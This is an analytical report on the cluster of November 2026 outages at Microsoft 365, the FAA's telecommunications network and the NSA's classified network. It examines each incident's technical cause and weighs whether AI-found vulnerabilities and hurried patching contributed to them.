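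In *How worried should we be about November's tech breakdowns?*, an article in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Clarke (2026) says that breakdowns are inevitable but that it is "a little unusual" for so many to happen so close together and across so many sectors, which seems about right.

### Separate faults under the same pressure

Chance and press attention might explain the cluster, but that wouldn't rule out AI as a cause. Pressure to patch could still be a common cause of separate faults, just as icy roads can cause separate crashes. The subheading of Walker's Axios article makes a similar distinction, saying that the outages probably weren't connected but the vulnerabilities they revealed might be.

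Perlroth gave one of the fullest versions of this reply in a thread that Rajan Menon later reposted on Substack. She accepted the skeptics' main factual claim, saying that what she was hearing did not contradict the message that most of the failures came from "screwy updates", but she wanted to explain why there were so many. She wrote that AI had helped researchers find three times as many vulnerabilities as in the same period of 2025, and that organizations were under enormous pressure to spend less time on each fix.

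Perlroth's most startling figure is that the average time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically start to use a flaw about a week before defenders get a fix. The average covers only flaws that somebody has exploited, and attackers have left the great majority alone, so it doesn't show that every patch comes too late.

The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. The Washington Post reported that security specialists had begun to call the previous month "Black October" because researchers had disclosed and fixed so many serious vulnerabilities, many of them with AI tools. Organizations would still have been installing those fixes in mid-November, but these would include thousands that had no outage.

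Several writers who rejected the panic found the patching explanation convincing. Dougherty (2026), in *Bolting the Door*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, dismisses talk of cyberattacks and calls AI-driven patching the most likely and most comforting explanation. Kuo lists the official explanations, including a router and a software release, complains that they are "frustratingly unremarkable", and then uses patching to connect the failures.

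Others did not find a mundane cause reassuring. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, a commentary in Fortune, agrees that the outages weren't attacks and calls that "the scary part". A company can hope to keep attackers out, but it can't stop updating its own systems.

Mark Neely, who advises company boards, goes further and rejects the assumption that failures are independent. Neely draws on Gary Marcus's warning about vulnerable code that AI produces at speed, agents with broad access to systems, and attackers who adopt new tools faster than defenders do. When all of these speed up together, Neely argues, failures start to arrive in clusters. Neely also concedes that nobody has shown how much of the recent trouble was malice, incompetence or coincidence.

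The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because events can become more frequent and remain independent. In the table above, raising the average from one outage per six days to two makes a cluster of six in a given window 28 times as likely, even though no outage affects another. Failures become dependent when something pushes many organizations to act at the same moment, such as a serious flaw in a programming language they all use, and a general increase in speed doesn't do that.

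Coincidence and AI-driven patching are compatible explanations. Hurried patches might be raising the number of outages throughout 2026. Some weeks would still be bad by chance, but they would be worse than the bad weeks of 2024. Herrman comes close to this view in the magazine piece, calling the cluster a coincidence but expecting such outages to become routine. If they do, something must be making them more common, perhaps AI or the age of the systems.

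The shared-pressure reply is weak because it can fit almost any finding. If the cause turns out to be a router, a software bug or a botched update, someone can always say that the engineers were in a hurry. The pressure counts as evidence only if it can be shown in a particular case, and the FAA's copper wires are an early sign that it won't be found in all of them.

Failed maintenance was also common before the surge in patches. On 14 January, the day of a large Verizon outage, Hochstein (2026) predicted in *Verizon outage report predictions*, on Surfing Complexity, that investigators would find planned maintenance among the causes. He said he knew nothing about what had happened and based his guess on the last four major telecom outages he had read about. Microsoft's record batch of fixes came six months later, in July. If maintenance was already the obvious guess in January, finding it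 behind an outage in November is only weak evidence that AI was involved.

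## Microsoft 365: what the preliminary report found

Microsoft has published two accounts of its outage. Customers received the first, the *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), on 15 November, three days after the failure began. Surfing Complexity noted that only customers seemed to have access to it, although somebody soon posted it on Reddit. Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's executive vice president for Copilot, agents and platform, posted a shorter version on X the next day. The final *Post Incident Report* (2026) came out on 20 November and changed some details that matter for the patching explanation.

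The basic story stayed the same. A fix Microsoft made in July contained a defect that did no harm for more than three months, until heavy traffic and a shortage of servers exposed it.

### A fix from July

The failure occurred in a network gateway, a large group of servers between users and the Microsoft 365 services. When someone opens Outlook, the app sends a request to a gateway server, which passes it to Exchange Online, the system that handles the mail.

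In July Microsoft began installing a fix on these servers. It said it had prepared the fix specifically for the gateways, and that neither the fix nor the defect applied to Windows more broadly. Microsoft extended the installation worldwide over several weeks without visible trouble.

The defect involved a lock, which a program running many tasks at once uses to let only one of them change a shared piece of data at a time. If too many tasks need the same lock, they spend more time waiting for it than working, which engineers call lock contention. On the gateways, contention in an internal Windows process used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding.

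Microsoft's load tests missed this partly because they tended to use weaker machines with fewer processor cores. A machine with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can end up waiting for the same lock. The newer, more powerful servers were therefore most at risk. Testing on weaker machines may have seemed cautious, since software that can handle a load on a weak machine can normally handle it on a strong one. The mix of traffic in the test laboratory also hid the problem.

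*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Lamanna's version of the key sentence, which says a latent defect left servers "overwhelmed and unresponsive under certain load conditions". It matches the customers' version except for omitting the word "Windows". Microsoft had some reason to be careful with that word in public, because people who run Windows might have worried about their own machines.

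Calling the bug "dormant" is slightly misleading. The altered code presumably ran on the gateways every day, but there were never enough simultaneous requests to jam it.

### What changed in November

On Wednesday 11 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. That evening (US time), shortly before the outage, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway from a second one, which Microsoft keeps separate so that services can switch between the two. Microsoft called this kind of move part of normal operations. Its account of the root cause doesn't explain why Teams had to move.

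| US Eastern time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 11 November, 8:07 p.m. | Thursday, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online |
| Until Thursday, 11:00 a.m. | Until 16:00 | Load rises gradually; isolated servers fail in some regions |
| Thursday, 11:03 a.m. | 16:03 | Monitoring detects more connection problems |
| Thursday, 11:17 a.m. | 16:17 | Automation starts to redirect traffic to other servers |
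| Thursday, 11:20 a.m. | 16:20 | High-priority alert; official start of the outage |
| Friday 13 November, 11:10 a.m. | Friday, 16:10 | Official end of the outage |

The Teams move comes closest to a triggering change, but it happened 15 hours before the failure, and no engineer had installed anything. Microsoft said the missing capacity had no impact on its own either.

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause failures together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each gateway server normally handles 100 requests a second at the busiest time of the US day, and that the defect freezes any server that receives more than 130. Adding Teams would raise the load to 120, and losing 14% of the servers instead would raise it to about 116, so either change would be safe alone. Both together raise it to about 140, and servers begin to freeze. If overnight traffic is half as heavy, each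 server receives only about 70 requests a second, so nobody notices the problem until the morning.

The real failure followed this pattern. It came late in the morning of a workday on the East Coast, as people on the West Coast were starting work. The isolated server failures in the hours before may have been early signs of the defect, but automated systems repaired them, so engineers may have had little reason to investigate.

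### How one frozen server led to thousands

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends that server's users to a healthy one. This normally protects the service, but on 12 November it gave the healthy servers more work and made them more likely to hit the same defect. In the invented example, once one server in ten has frozen, each of the others receives about 155 requests a second, so more of them freeze and the load on the rest rises again.

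Within two hours the defect had spread across the fleet, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had kept arriving, each working server would have received at least five times its usual share.

This is the type of cascading failure that Liz Fong-Jones described. Microsoft had grouped the gateway's thousands of units into regions to contain such failures, but the damage spread across regions because of what Microsoft called "a separate issue". Microsoft gave no further detail about that issue in the preliminary report's account of the root cause, although the issue may be why the outage was global rather than regional.

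### Why recovery took almost 24 hours

Restarting the servers didn't work at first. Millions of programs were still trying to connect, so each server that came back was immediately overwhelmed and froze again. Microsoft's automated recovery system was not built to handle so many failed servers at once.

The age of the defect was another obstacle. Microsoft has tools for undoing a bad change, such as returning to the previous version or switching off a feature. Constantin reports that, according to Lamanna, these could not quickly reverse a bug from several months before. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the affected code. They then took groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half of a region, to install the update and restart the servers before letting traffic return.

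Engineers first had to find the defect. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, relays a Reuters report on internal memos about the response. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across several tracking systems. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, compared the situation to a "fog of war".

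The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Clearing the email backlog took longer, and Microsoft didn't declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC on Saturday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

The outage affected email most because Exchange Online is too large to move to the other gateway. Microsoft did move Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, and said Teams chats and meetings worked normally for most of the outage. Early reports of a day-long Teams failure therefore seem too broad, but they may have been right for some customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reported that Britain's National Health Service had been without email and Teams all day. Microsoft acknowledged that the severity varied by region and by how people connected.

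The outage is usually said to have reached 74 countries, as in KIRO 7's *Microsoft attributes massive global email outage to technical issue* (2026). Microsoft described the outage as global, so 74 may be the number of countries where people reported trouble. McMillan (2026) wrote in The Wall Street Journal article *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that more than 450 million users couldn't send or receive email. That is probably closer to an upper limit, because Microsoft said that the outage affected "most users" of features that rely on Exchange Online and that some of them had partial or intermittent access.

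The preliminary report mentioned only delays, but the final one revealed that some emails never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). In one of the memos that Landymore describes, Jason Henderson, who runs the core Microsoft 365 business, told staff that no earlier Exchange Online incident had affected customers so much. Microsoft now wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by giving engineers more AI agents to help with diagnosis.

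### What Microsoft said about AI

Microsoft's clearest statement about AI is a 13 November post from the company's own X account, which Windows Central reproduces: "This was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents." The post doesn't name an official. Microsoft published it while engineers were still restoring service, and promised a full report after its review.

The post rules out both an attack and a mistake by an AI agent. Automation played a large part in the outage, since one automated system moved Teams and another spread the load from frozen servers to healthy ones. But companies used software to redirect traffic long before AI agents existed, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests a language model made either decision.

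The slash makes it unclear whether the statement also covers AI-written code. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, paraphrased it as a denial that "AI agents" were involved. Windows Central read it more broadly, and its headline said that Microsoft "insists it wasn't AI that caused it". On that reading, Microsoft denied that a language model wrote the July fix, and arguably also that the fix repaired a flaw AI had found.

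A short post is weak support for the broad reading. The author probably wasn't thinking about AI-driven patching, because the reports about private talks with Congress came out days later. The author also may not have known how a colleague had written a piece of code in the summer. Microsoft had an interest in clearing AI agents quickly because it sells them, though a false denial would have been risky with so many engineers working on the outage.

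The preliminary report's explanation of the root cause does not mention AI. Microsoft did not say there whether a person or a model wrote the fix, or how anyone found the problem that it repaired. Microsoft also did not repeat the denial of an attack there, although the failure it described could have happened without one. Leaving AI out does not amount to denying that it was involved, but it isn't suspicious either, because an engineer explaining why servers froze can leave out how a colleague wrote the code.

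It is hard to tell from the defect itself whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Programmers were causing lock contention long before models could write software, and a model could make the same mistake.

### Was the July fix a security patch?

Microsoft called the July change a "fix," so it was a patch in the broad sense. The patching explanation applies only if the change fixed a vulnerability that AI had found or had made more urgent to repair. Microsoft did not say in the preliminary report what the fix was for.

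The date somewhat supports the patching explanation. Microsoft released its first record batch of security fixes in July, so its engineers were repairing an unusual number of vulnerabilities. Companies also tend to say little about security flaws, which might explain why Microsoft didn't describe this one.

Several details point the other way, including how Microsoft ended the outage. Its engineers returned the code to what the report calls a "previously known good state". If the July fix had closed a security hole, undoing it could have reopened the hole on servers that handle email for much of the world. Microsoft might have accepted that risk in an emergency or protected the servers another way. "Good" might also only mean "stable", but it would be an odd description of code with a known vulnerability.

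The fix also applied only to Microsoft's own gateways. Most of the vulnerabilities in the monthly counts are in products that customers run themselves, so Microsoft has to send them the repairs. In the final report, Microsoft specified that the defect was in a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from the standard version of Windows. An AI model could have found a vulnerability in that configuration, but this would be a different kind of discovery from the ones behind the record totals.

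In its post on X, Microsoft traced the outage to an issue "during an earlier network capacity upgrade" that surfaced after "a recent network change". The recent change was probably the Teams move. If the earlier upgrade was the July fix, it was meant to let the gateways carry more traffic and had nothing to do with security. However, the Friday post and the Sunday report don't match exactly, and engineers may have revised their understanding in between.

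These details suggest that the July change was probably not a security patch. Microsoft has not disclosed its internal records of the fix, which could settle the question.

Haste is a poor explanation for this outage. Microsoft took several weeks to install the July fix everywhere, then ran it under real traffic for more than three months, a longer trial than most patches get. The laboratory tests missed the problem because they used the wrong machines and traffic, so another month of them would probably have produced the same result.

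That makes Microsoft's case different from the clinic's, where two weeks of ordinary testing would have exposed the limit. AI could still have played a weaker role if the fix was written only because AI had found the flaw. The lesson would then be that more patches bring more defects, however carefully people install them.

One other possible link to patching comes from November. Microsoft attributed the missing 14% of capacity to "an unrelated issue from the previous day" in its preliminary report and to "planned maintenance" in its final report. Both could be true if the maintenance went wrong or took longer than expected. Microsoft had released its monthly security fixes on Tuesday 10 November, and the servers were out of service the next day, so some of the servers might have been down to receive those fixes.

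This is speculation, because planned maintenance includes many jobs, such as replacing disks, and neither description mentions security. If the guess is right, the patches may have worked correctly and contributed to the outage only by making servers unavailable to the gateway on a busy day.

### Choosing one cause

Price (2026), in the Fox Business article *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that the July bug triggered the outage. In its final report, Microsoft said instead that low capacity and heavy traffic had triggered the bug. The difference is partly one of wording, but it affects what counts as the cause.

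A common test of whether a factor caused an outage is whether the outage would still have happened without it. Microsoft said the other conditions would have caused no disruption without the July defect. But by its account the defect alone was also harmless, and had done no harm from July to November. If Teams had stayed on its own gateway, there might have been no outage that Thursday. Because several factors pass the test, it doesn't identify a single cause.

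Microsoft named the defect as the cause because the gateway should have handled the other conditions. This standard is reasonable. People usually blame a fire on faulty wiring, even though the fire also needed oxygen. Engineers can also fix a defect, but they can't control how much email people in North America send.

By the same standard, though, the failed barriers between regions and the recovery system that couldn't restart the servers are also partly to blame, because both were supposed to work. The July defect explains why servers froze, but it doesn't fully explain why the failure became global or lasted almost a day.

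AI could therefore have contributed to some parts of the outage and not others. A model might have written the July code but had nothing to do with the barriers. AI-found flaws might have filled the maintenance schedule while a person made the original mistake. There is no evidence for either possibility, and a tally that gives each outage a single cause could not record either one.

Latent defects also make timing a poor guide to the cause of an outage. Anyone who had looked only at what Microsoft installed in the week before the outage would have missed the July fix. Similarly, a month without outages after a rush of security patches doesn't prove that the patches were safe, because they may have introduced defects that cause failures only under heavy traffic.

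## The FAA ground stop: a router, an old network and a new AI tool

The FAA's trouble began a little over four hours after Microsoft's outage officially ended. This time there was an obvious trigger, since a technician in Arkansas was installing a new router, a device that directs network traffic, that afternoon. Many people still suspected AI because the agency had just expanded an AI planning tool nationwide.

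### The router at El Dorado

The failure happened in the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI), the private network that carries radar data and voice communications between the agency's facilities. L3Harris, a defense contractor, designed FTI and runs it for the agency. It connects more than 4,400 sites, according to a company profile of the program (L3Harris, 2025). The network dates to 2002, according to *FAA Enterprise Network Services (FENS)*, an overview by the industry association ATCA of the system that will eventually replace FTI.

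Parts of FTI still run on copper wire, and L3Harris has been moving them to fiber optic cable. In May, L3Harris (2026) announced that the upgrade was half finished. By November it was more than 70% complete, and one of the remaining sites was in El Dorado, Arkansas.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December what had happened there. L3Harris first tried to install the new equipment on 21 October and failed, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The company tried again on 13 November, but a fault in the main fiber line kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician didn't realize the line was faulty and "ultimately forced it through," Bedford said, as quoted in the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Bedford said this set off a flood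 of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood then spread across the network.

The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Surfing Complexity, which links to the FAA's Q&A page.

### How one site disrupted 17 control centers

A few hundred messages a second is very little traffic, even for an old network. Recht, who watched the officials' press conference on 14 November, explains that the messages did so much damage because they congested the "control plane" of the other routers.

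A router forwards data, which specialized hardware can do very quickly, and works out where the data should go, partly by exchanging messages with other routers. The part that works out where data should go is called the control plane. It usually runs on an ordinary processor, which is slow in an old router. Connection attempts use up this processor's time even if they carry almost no data.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old router can handle 150 control messages a second and starts to receive 250. It falls behind by 100 messages every second. After a minute, 6,000 are waiting, and a new message from a neighboring router waits 40 seconds to be processed. The neighbor may mark the router as failed and look for another path, which creates more messages for the routers that are still keeping up. Some data gets through the whole time, so the problem looks like a bad connection rather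 than a complete failure.

Controllers saw something similar. The Associated Press reported that signals at the 17 affected centers became intermittent, at times on both the primary and the backup lines. A backup line protects a center against a cut cable, but it is much less useful if the same flood reaches both lines. Bedford said the flood at El Dorado started on the backup line.

The age of the equipment probably made this worse. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the routers due for replacement were about 25 years old and should have been removed in 2006, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), a summary of early press reports. He also said the FAA's newer equipment had kept working.

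L3Harris advertises FTI as 99.99971% reliable, or about 90 seconds of downtime a year. If that is an average across the network's roughly 29,000 services, it doesn't distinguish between lines failing one at a time and many failing at once. The FAA can work around one bad line, but it had no good way to handle trouble at most of its centers at the same time.

Engineers had trouble finding the source of the flood because, according to Recht, the maintenance records were on paper. The network stabilized once they took the El Dorado router offline. That is good evidence that the router was sending the harmful messages, though it doesn't explain why.

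### How long it lasted and how many flights it affected

Duffy said the trouble started at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The interval is 4 hours and 39 minutes, which is probably why some reports give four hours and others five.

More than 3,500 planes were in the air when the stop began. Duffy said radar and communications never went out completely, and the FAA describes the stop as a precaution. NPR's phrase "a complete shutdown" is therefore more accurate for departures than for the network.

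The number of flights affected is less certain. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, puts cancellations alone at nearly 20,000, but Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, a trade press article, counts nearly 10,000. The higher cancellation counts probably include delayed flights, in which case about 10,000 is the better estimate.

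### A bad installation or incompatible routers?

The official explanation changed several times. On the day of the ground stop, unnamed sources said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The next day, Duffy blamed a faulty router installed during "routine maintenance" (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Duffy also said "We haven't determined what the fault was", and left open whether the user, the installer or the router was to blame.

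By 15 November the FAA and L3Harris were testing the El Dorado router and another in Texas. The FBI and two network equipment makers, Juniper and Cisco, were helping them, according to Kite's *FAA ground stop* (2026). Two days later the FAA paused the installation of new Juniper routers, the Associated Press reported in *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026).

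L3Harris published its own explanation on 30 November, the evening before Bedford testified. It said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fiber had made the problem worse. It asked the manufacturer of one type to change the software, but didn't name the manufacturer. Bedford instead emphasized the "bad installation", which ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes as the preliminary root cause.

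Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, rejected any blame. It told Burke that the device L3Harris had installed performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". HPE also said it does not make the router that needs the software change. If so, the change is for the other router type in the incompatible pair.

Each of these accounts suits the organization that gave it. If the routers were incompatible, the contractor's technician looks less careless. If the installation was bad, the blame falls on the contractor instead of the FAA, and if the device worked as configured, it falls on whoever configured it. But all three accounts could be largely true. The incompatibility may have gone unnoticed until the technician exposed it by forcing the installation through on a faulty line.

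The router in Texas is evidence for L3Harris's version. L3Harris had installed it a few weeks earlier, and it also had problems, which one bad installation in Arkansas wouldn't explain. But L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. That suggests something was unusual about El Dorado, such as the faulty line, unless few of the other sites had the same combination of routers.

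It therefore seems fairly safe to say that a flood of messages saturated FTI and that the El Dorado router sent many of them. The explanation for the router's behavior is still a hypothesis. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

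The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee is also investigating. Bedford told its aviation subcommittee that the FAA would watch its contractors more closely, but many of the members' questions were about money. A few days before the ground stop, the administration had asked for $30 billion to upgrade air traffic control, and it raised the request to $50 billion afterward. When Representative Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, asked why the request had grown so quickly, Bedford said the answer was "above my pay grade". A Senate panel scheduled a hearing, "Preventing the Next Ground Stop", for 2 December, with Duffy as a witness.

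Officials have a reason to stress the age of the network because of the budget request, so their account warrants some caution. They have less reason to invent a failed installation, which would embarrass an agency that wants billions of dollars to install more equipment.

### Why people suspected SMART

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had expanded an AI tool called SMART to all 22 of its en-route regions. Recht recalls that people on social media linked the two almost immediately.

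SMART helps the FAA plan air traffic. It runs in the cloud and combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty, to recommend schedules and routes. For example, if storms were likely to block a busy route, a tool like this might suggest rerouting some flights and delaying others. The FAA's specialists review the recommendations.

On 13 November Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened that day. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he said SMART is not connected to the core systems controllers use to track flights, and the tool's vendor, Air Space Intelligence, also denied any link. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin said there was "zero evidence" of a rogue AI system, although investigators had not yet ruled one out.

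Duffy ruled out SMART a day before telling reporters that nobody had determined the fault. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since an engineer who knows that two systems are separate can rule one out before diagnosing the other. But SMART could be separate from the systems that track flights and still use FTI. L3Harris says that FTI supports an administrative network as well as the one for air traffic, so it may well carry some of SMART's data.

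The later findings are stronger evidence than the denial because they can all be explained without SMART. The first installation at El Dorado failed on 21 October, 20 days before the FAA expanded SMART. The flood came from a router that a technician had just forced into service, and the network recovered when engineers disconnected the router.

A minor role is harder to rule out. Extra traffic for SMART could in principle have left the old routers with less spare capacity, as the Teams traffic did with Microsoft's gateway. Nobody has offered evidence that this happened, and a planning tool that mostly reads data would probably add little to the control messages that overwhelmed the routers.

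### Modernization or a security patch?

AI could have led the FAA to replace the router even if no AI tool touched the network. The patching explanation therefore needs a different test, which is whether L3Harris was installing the new router to close a vulnerability or to modernize old equipment.

Modernization was clearly the main purpose. On its page about the upgrade, L3Harris lists fiber optic lines in place of copper, satellite and wireless links for difficult locations, and newer equipment at data hubs. It also lists "enhanced cybersecurity monitoring at every connection point", so the work had a security benefit, but L3Harris doesn't mention repairing a particular flaw.

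The timing also counts against AI-driven patching as the reason for the upgrade. The upgrade was half finished in May, two months before Microsoft's first record batch of security fixes, and the old routers were 20 years overdue for replacement. After the first attempt at El Dorado failed, L3Harris waited 23 days to try again, which would be slow for an emergency patch. The FAA was also willing to pause the installation of new Juniper routers after the outage, which would have been risky if they were fixing a dangerous security flaw.

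Bedford told the subcommittee that "we learned about a vulnerability in the system". In context, he seems to have meant a weakness that the accident exposed, not a flaw that the technician had come to fix. That weakness could still turn out to be a security vulnerability. If one misbehaving router can disrupt most of the country's control centers, an attacker who gained control of a router might be able to do the same on purpose. The software change that L3Harris has requested would then be a security patch, but one that the outage prompted.

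Haste may have played a part. In its May announcement, L3Harris boasted of modernizing at "unprecedented speed", and forcing an installation through on a Friday afternoon, when many planes are in the air, looks hasty. A more patient technician might have tested the fiber line first. But the hurry could have come from the contractor's schedule, an administration eager to show progress on its overhaul, or a person who wanted to finish a job that had already failed once. L3Harris says it tested and qualified the network's equipment for years. If that's true, it doesn't sound like a rush to beat attackers.

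Officials, including Clayton before Congress, have suggested that advances in computing make old systems age faster. AI might therefore have made the FAA more anxious to replace its copper lines. That would be a very weak form of the patching explanation, and it would apply to nearly every upgrade in 2026.

The FAA's earlier failures also show that its network can break down without AI. The previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, raised fears of a cyberattack too, until the agency found that contract workers had deleted critical files. In September 2025 a telecommunications failure stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. Falcon (2025) reported for CBS News that the FAA partly blamed L3Harris, saying the company had not made sure that the backups worked.

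The closest precedent is an earlier breakdown on the same network, when the contractor was still called Harris. eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* reports that Harris installed a replacement router during planned maintenance. The router turned out to be faulty and failed to switch to its backup, so pilots across the country had to file their flight plans by email or fax.

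## The NSA network: the outage most directly tied to a patch

Officials have been more specific about the NSA's outage than about most of the others. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said staff had been patching PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers and builds web pages. Four weeks earlier, the PHP project had fixed two severe vulnerabilities that researchers had reported with the help of AI models.

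Of the six outages, the NSA network's best supports the patching explanation, but that explanation rests on three claims that each need separate evidence: that a patch caused the outage, that the patch fixed a flaw AI had found, and that the NSA hurried because it feared attackers with AI. The same test applies to any outage that people blame on AI-driven patching.

### Three days of trouble at Fort Meade

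Citing unnamed insiders, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the outage around noon on Tuesday 17 November in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*. DiMolfetta wrote that there was no immediate sign of a cyberattack and that a series of software upgrades might be to blame.

NSANet had intermittent outages on Tuesday, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). *NSA’s Classified Network Was Disrupted. What Does That Mean for National Security?* (Ventura, 2026) quotes the phrase "temporary degradation". The agency told staff at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, to stagger their arrivals, then closed the campus to most of them by evening. On Wednesday a source told Matishak that the network was working, but managers were still spacing out arrivals because logging in strained it more than anything else.

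The disruption lasted three days. According to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), a recorded message told employees on Friday morning that the agency was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions". An NSA site in Georgia that focuses on the Middle East also had interruptions. Two unnamed sources said that intelligence work did not suffer and that the agency could still support President Trump's trip to Asia. Outsiders can't check this, and a spy agency would have good reason to play down the harm.

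### Did a patch cause it?

Clayton said in a television interview that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". His wording could include systems outside the NSA, but Matishak presents it as an explanation of the NSANet outage. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites Clayton and multiple other sources for the link to PHP patches, and Matishak's source involved in the response said Clayton was correct.

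The finding that a patch caused the outage is therefore well supported, since a senior official said so on the record and several anonymous sources agreed. But none of them explained which systems failed to restart or why, as a post-incident report would.

A programming language for websites could disrupt a classified network because internal networks often have their own web pages for signing in, finding documents and sending messages. If the program behind a sign-in page doesn't start after an update, staff can't get in, even if every cable and router is working.

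The October fix was also risky to install. Both flaws were in PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP server uses. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, explained in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that this made the flaws hard to fix without slowing PHP down, breaking compatibility or forcing changes to extensions, the add-on modules that other programmers write. A server with an extension that relied on the old behavior might not restart after the update.

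Old software could have caused similar trouble. The PHP project released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and the NSA told organizations to replace versions too old to patch. Moving a program from a very old version to a current one changes far more than the flawed code. Either problem would fit Clayton's description, but the agency's PHP versions and extensions are not public.

### Who found the PHP flaws

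Security researchers nicknamed the vulnerabilities PHP2Shell. An attacker with no password could use them to run commands on someone else's server. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) say in *PHP2Shell*, a post for the security company Wiz, that PHP powers 70% of all websites and that every version from the past decade has at least one of the flaws.

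PHP limits how much memory each request can use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who carefully arranged this data could run their own code on the server. The other flaw was similar. After a fatal error, PHP could keep a reference to memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

| Date | Event |
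|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory-limit flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw as a serious danger |
| 24 August | Wiz reports more ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways to attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, and the NSA calls for immediate patching |
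| 23 October | Another PHP flaw becomes public |
| 17 November | NSANet fails |
| 19 November | News of fixes for seven more critical PHP flaws |

On 18 November Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether a person or an AI had found the vulnerability behind the NSA's patch. If the vulnerability was PHP2Shell, a person and an AI each played a part in finding it.

People were the first to notice signs of the memory-limit flaw. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP, partly by reading the code by hand, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). A developer working for the foundation noticed the signs while fixing one of the issues from that audit. The developers suspected an attack was possible but found no way to carry one out. They also couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation now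 calls the delay a "structural failure".

AI helped show how dangerous the flaw was. Calif found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Tzadik and colleagues write that AI models let them build working attacks on several popular website programs within hours, even though an attack required a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage. A powerful model was not always enough. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the flaw's full impact.

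OpenAI sells AI models and Wiz sells security products, so both benefit from a story about AI finding what people missed. The foundation's account is more convincing because the foundation makes an embarrassing admission in it, that PHP's own developers had seen signs of the problem two years earlier. The foundation also confirms that the August reports sped up the work. From 11 August the fix was the top priority for its security staff, who eventually worked on it around the clock, and the project released it 71 days later.

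It is therefore fair to say "AI found the flaw" if that means people using AI proved the flaw was dangerous, which made a patch urgent. It doesn't mean that AI wrote the patch. Dougherty says AI agents often help write critical security updates, but the foundation says a person works on every PHP patch. A model could still have helped, but nobody has reported that AI-written code broke NSANet.

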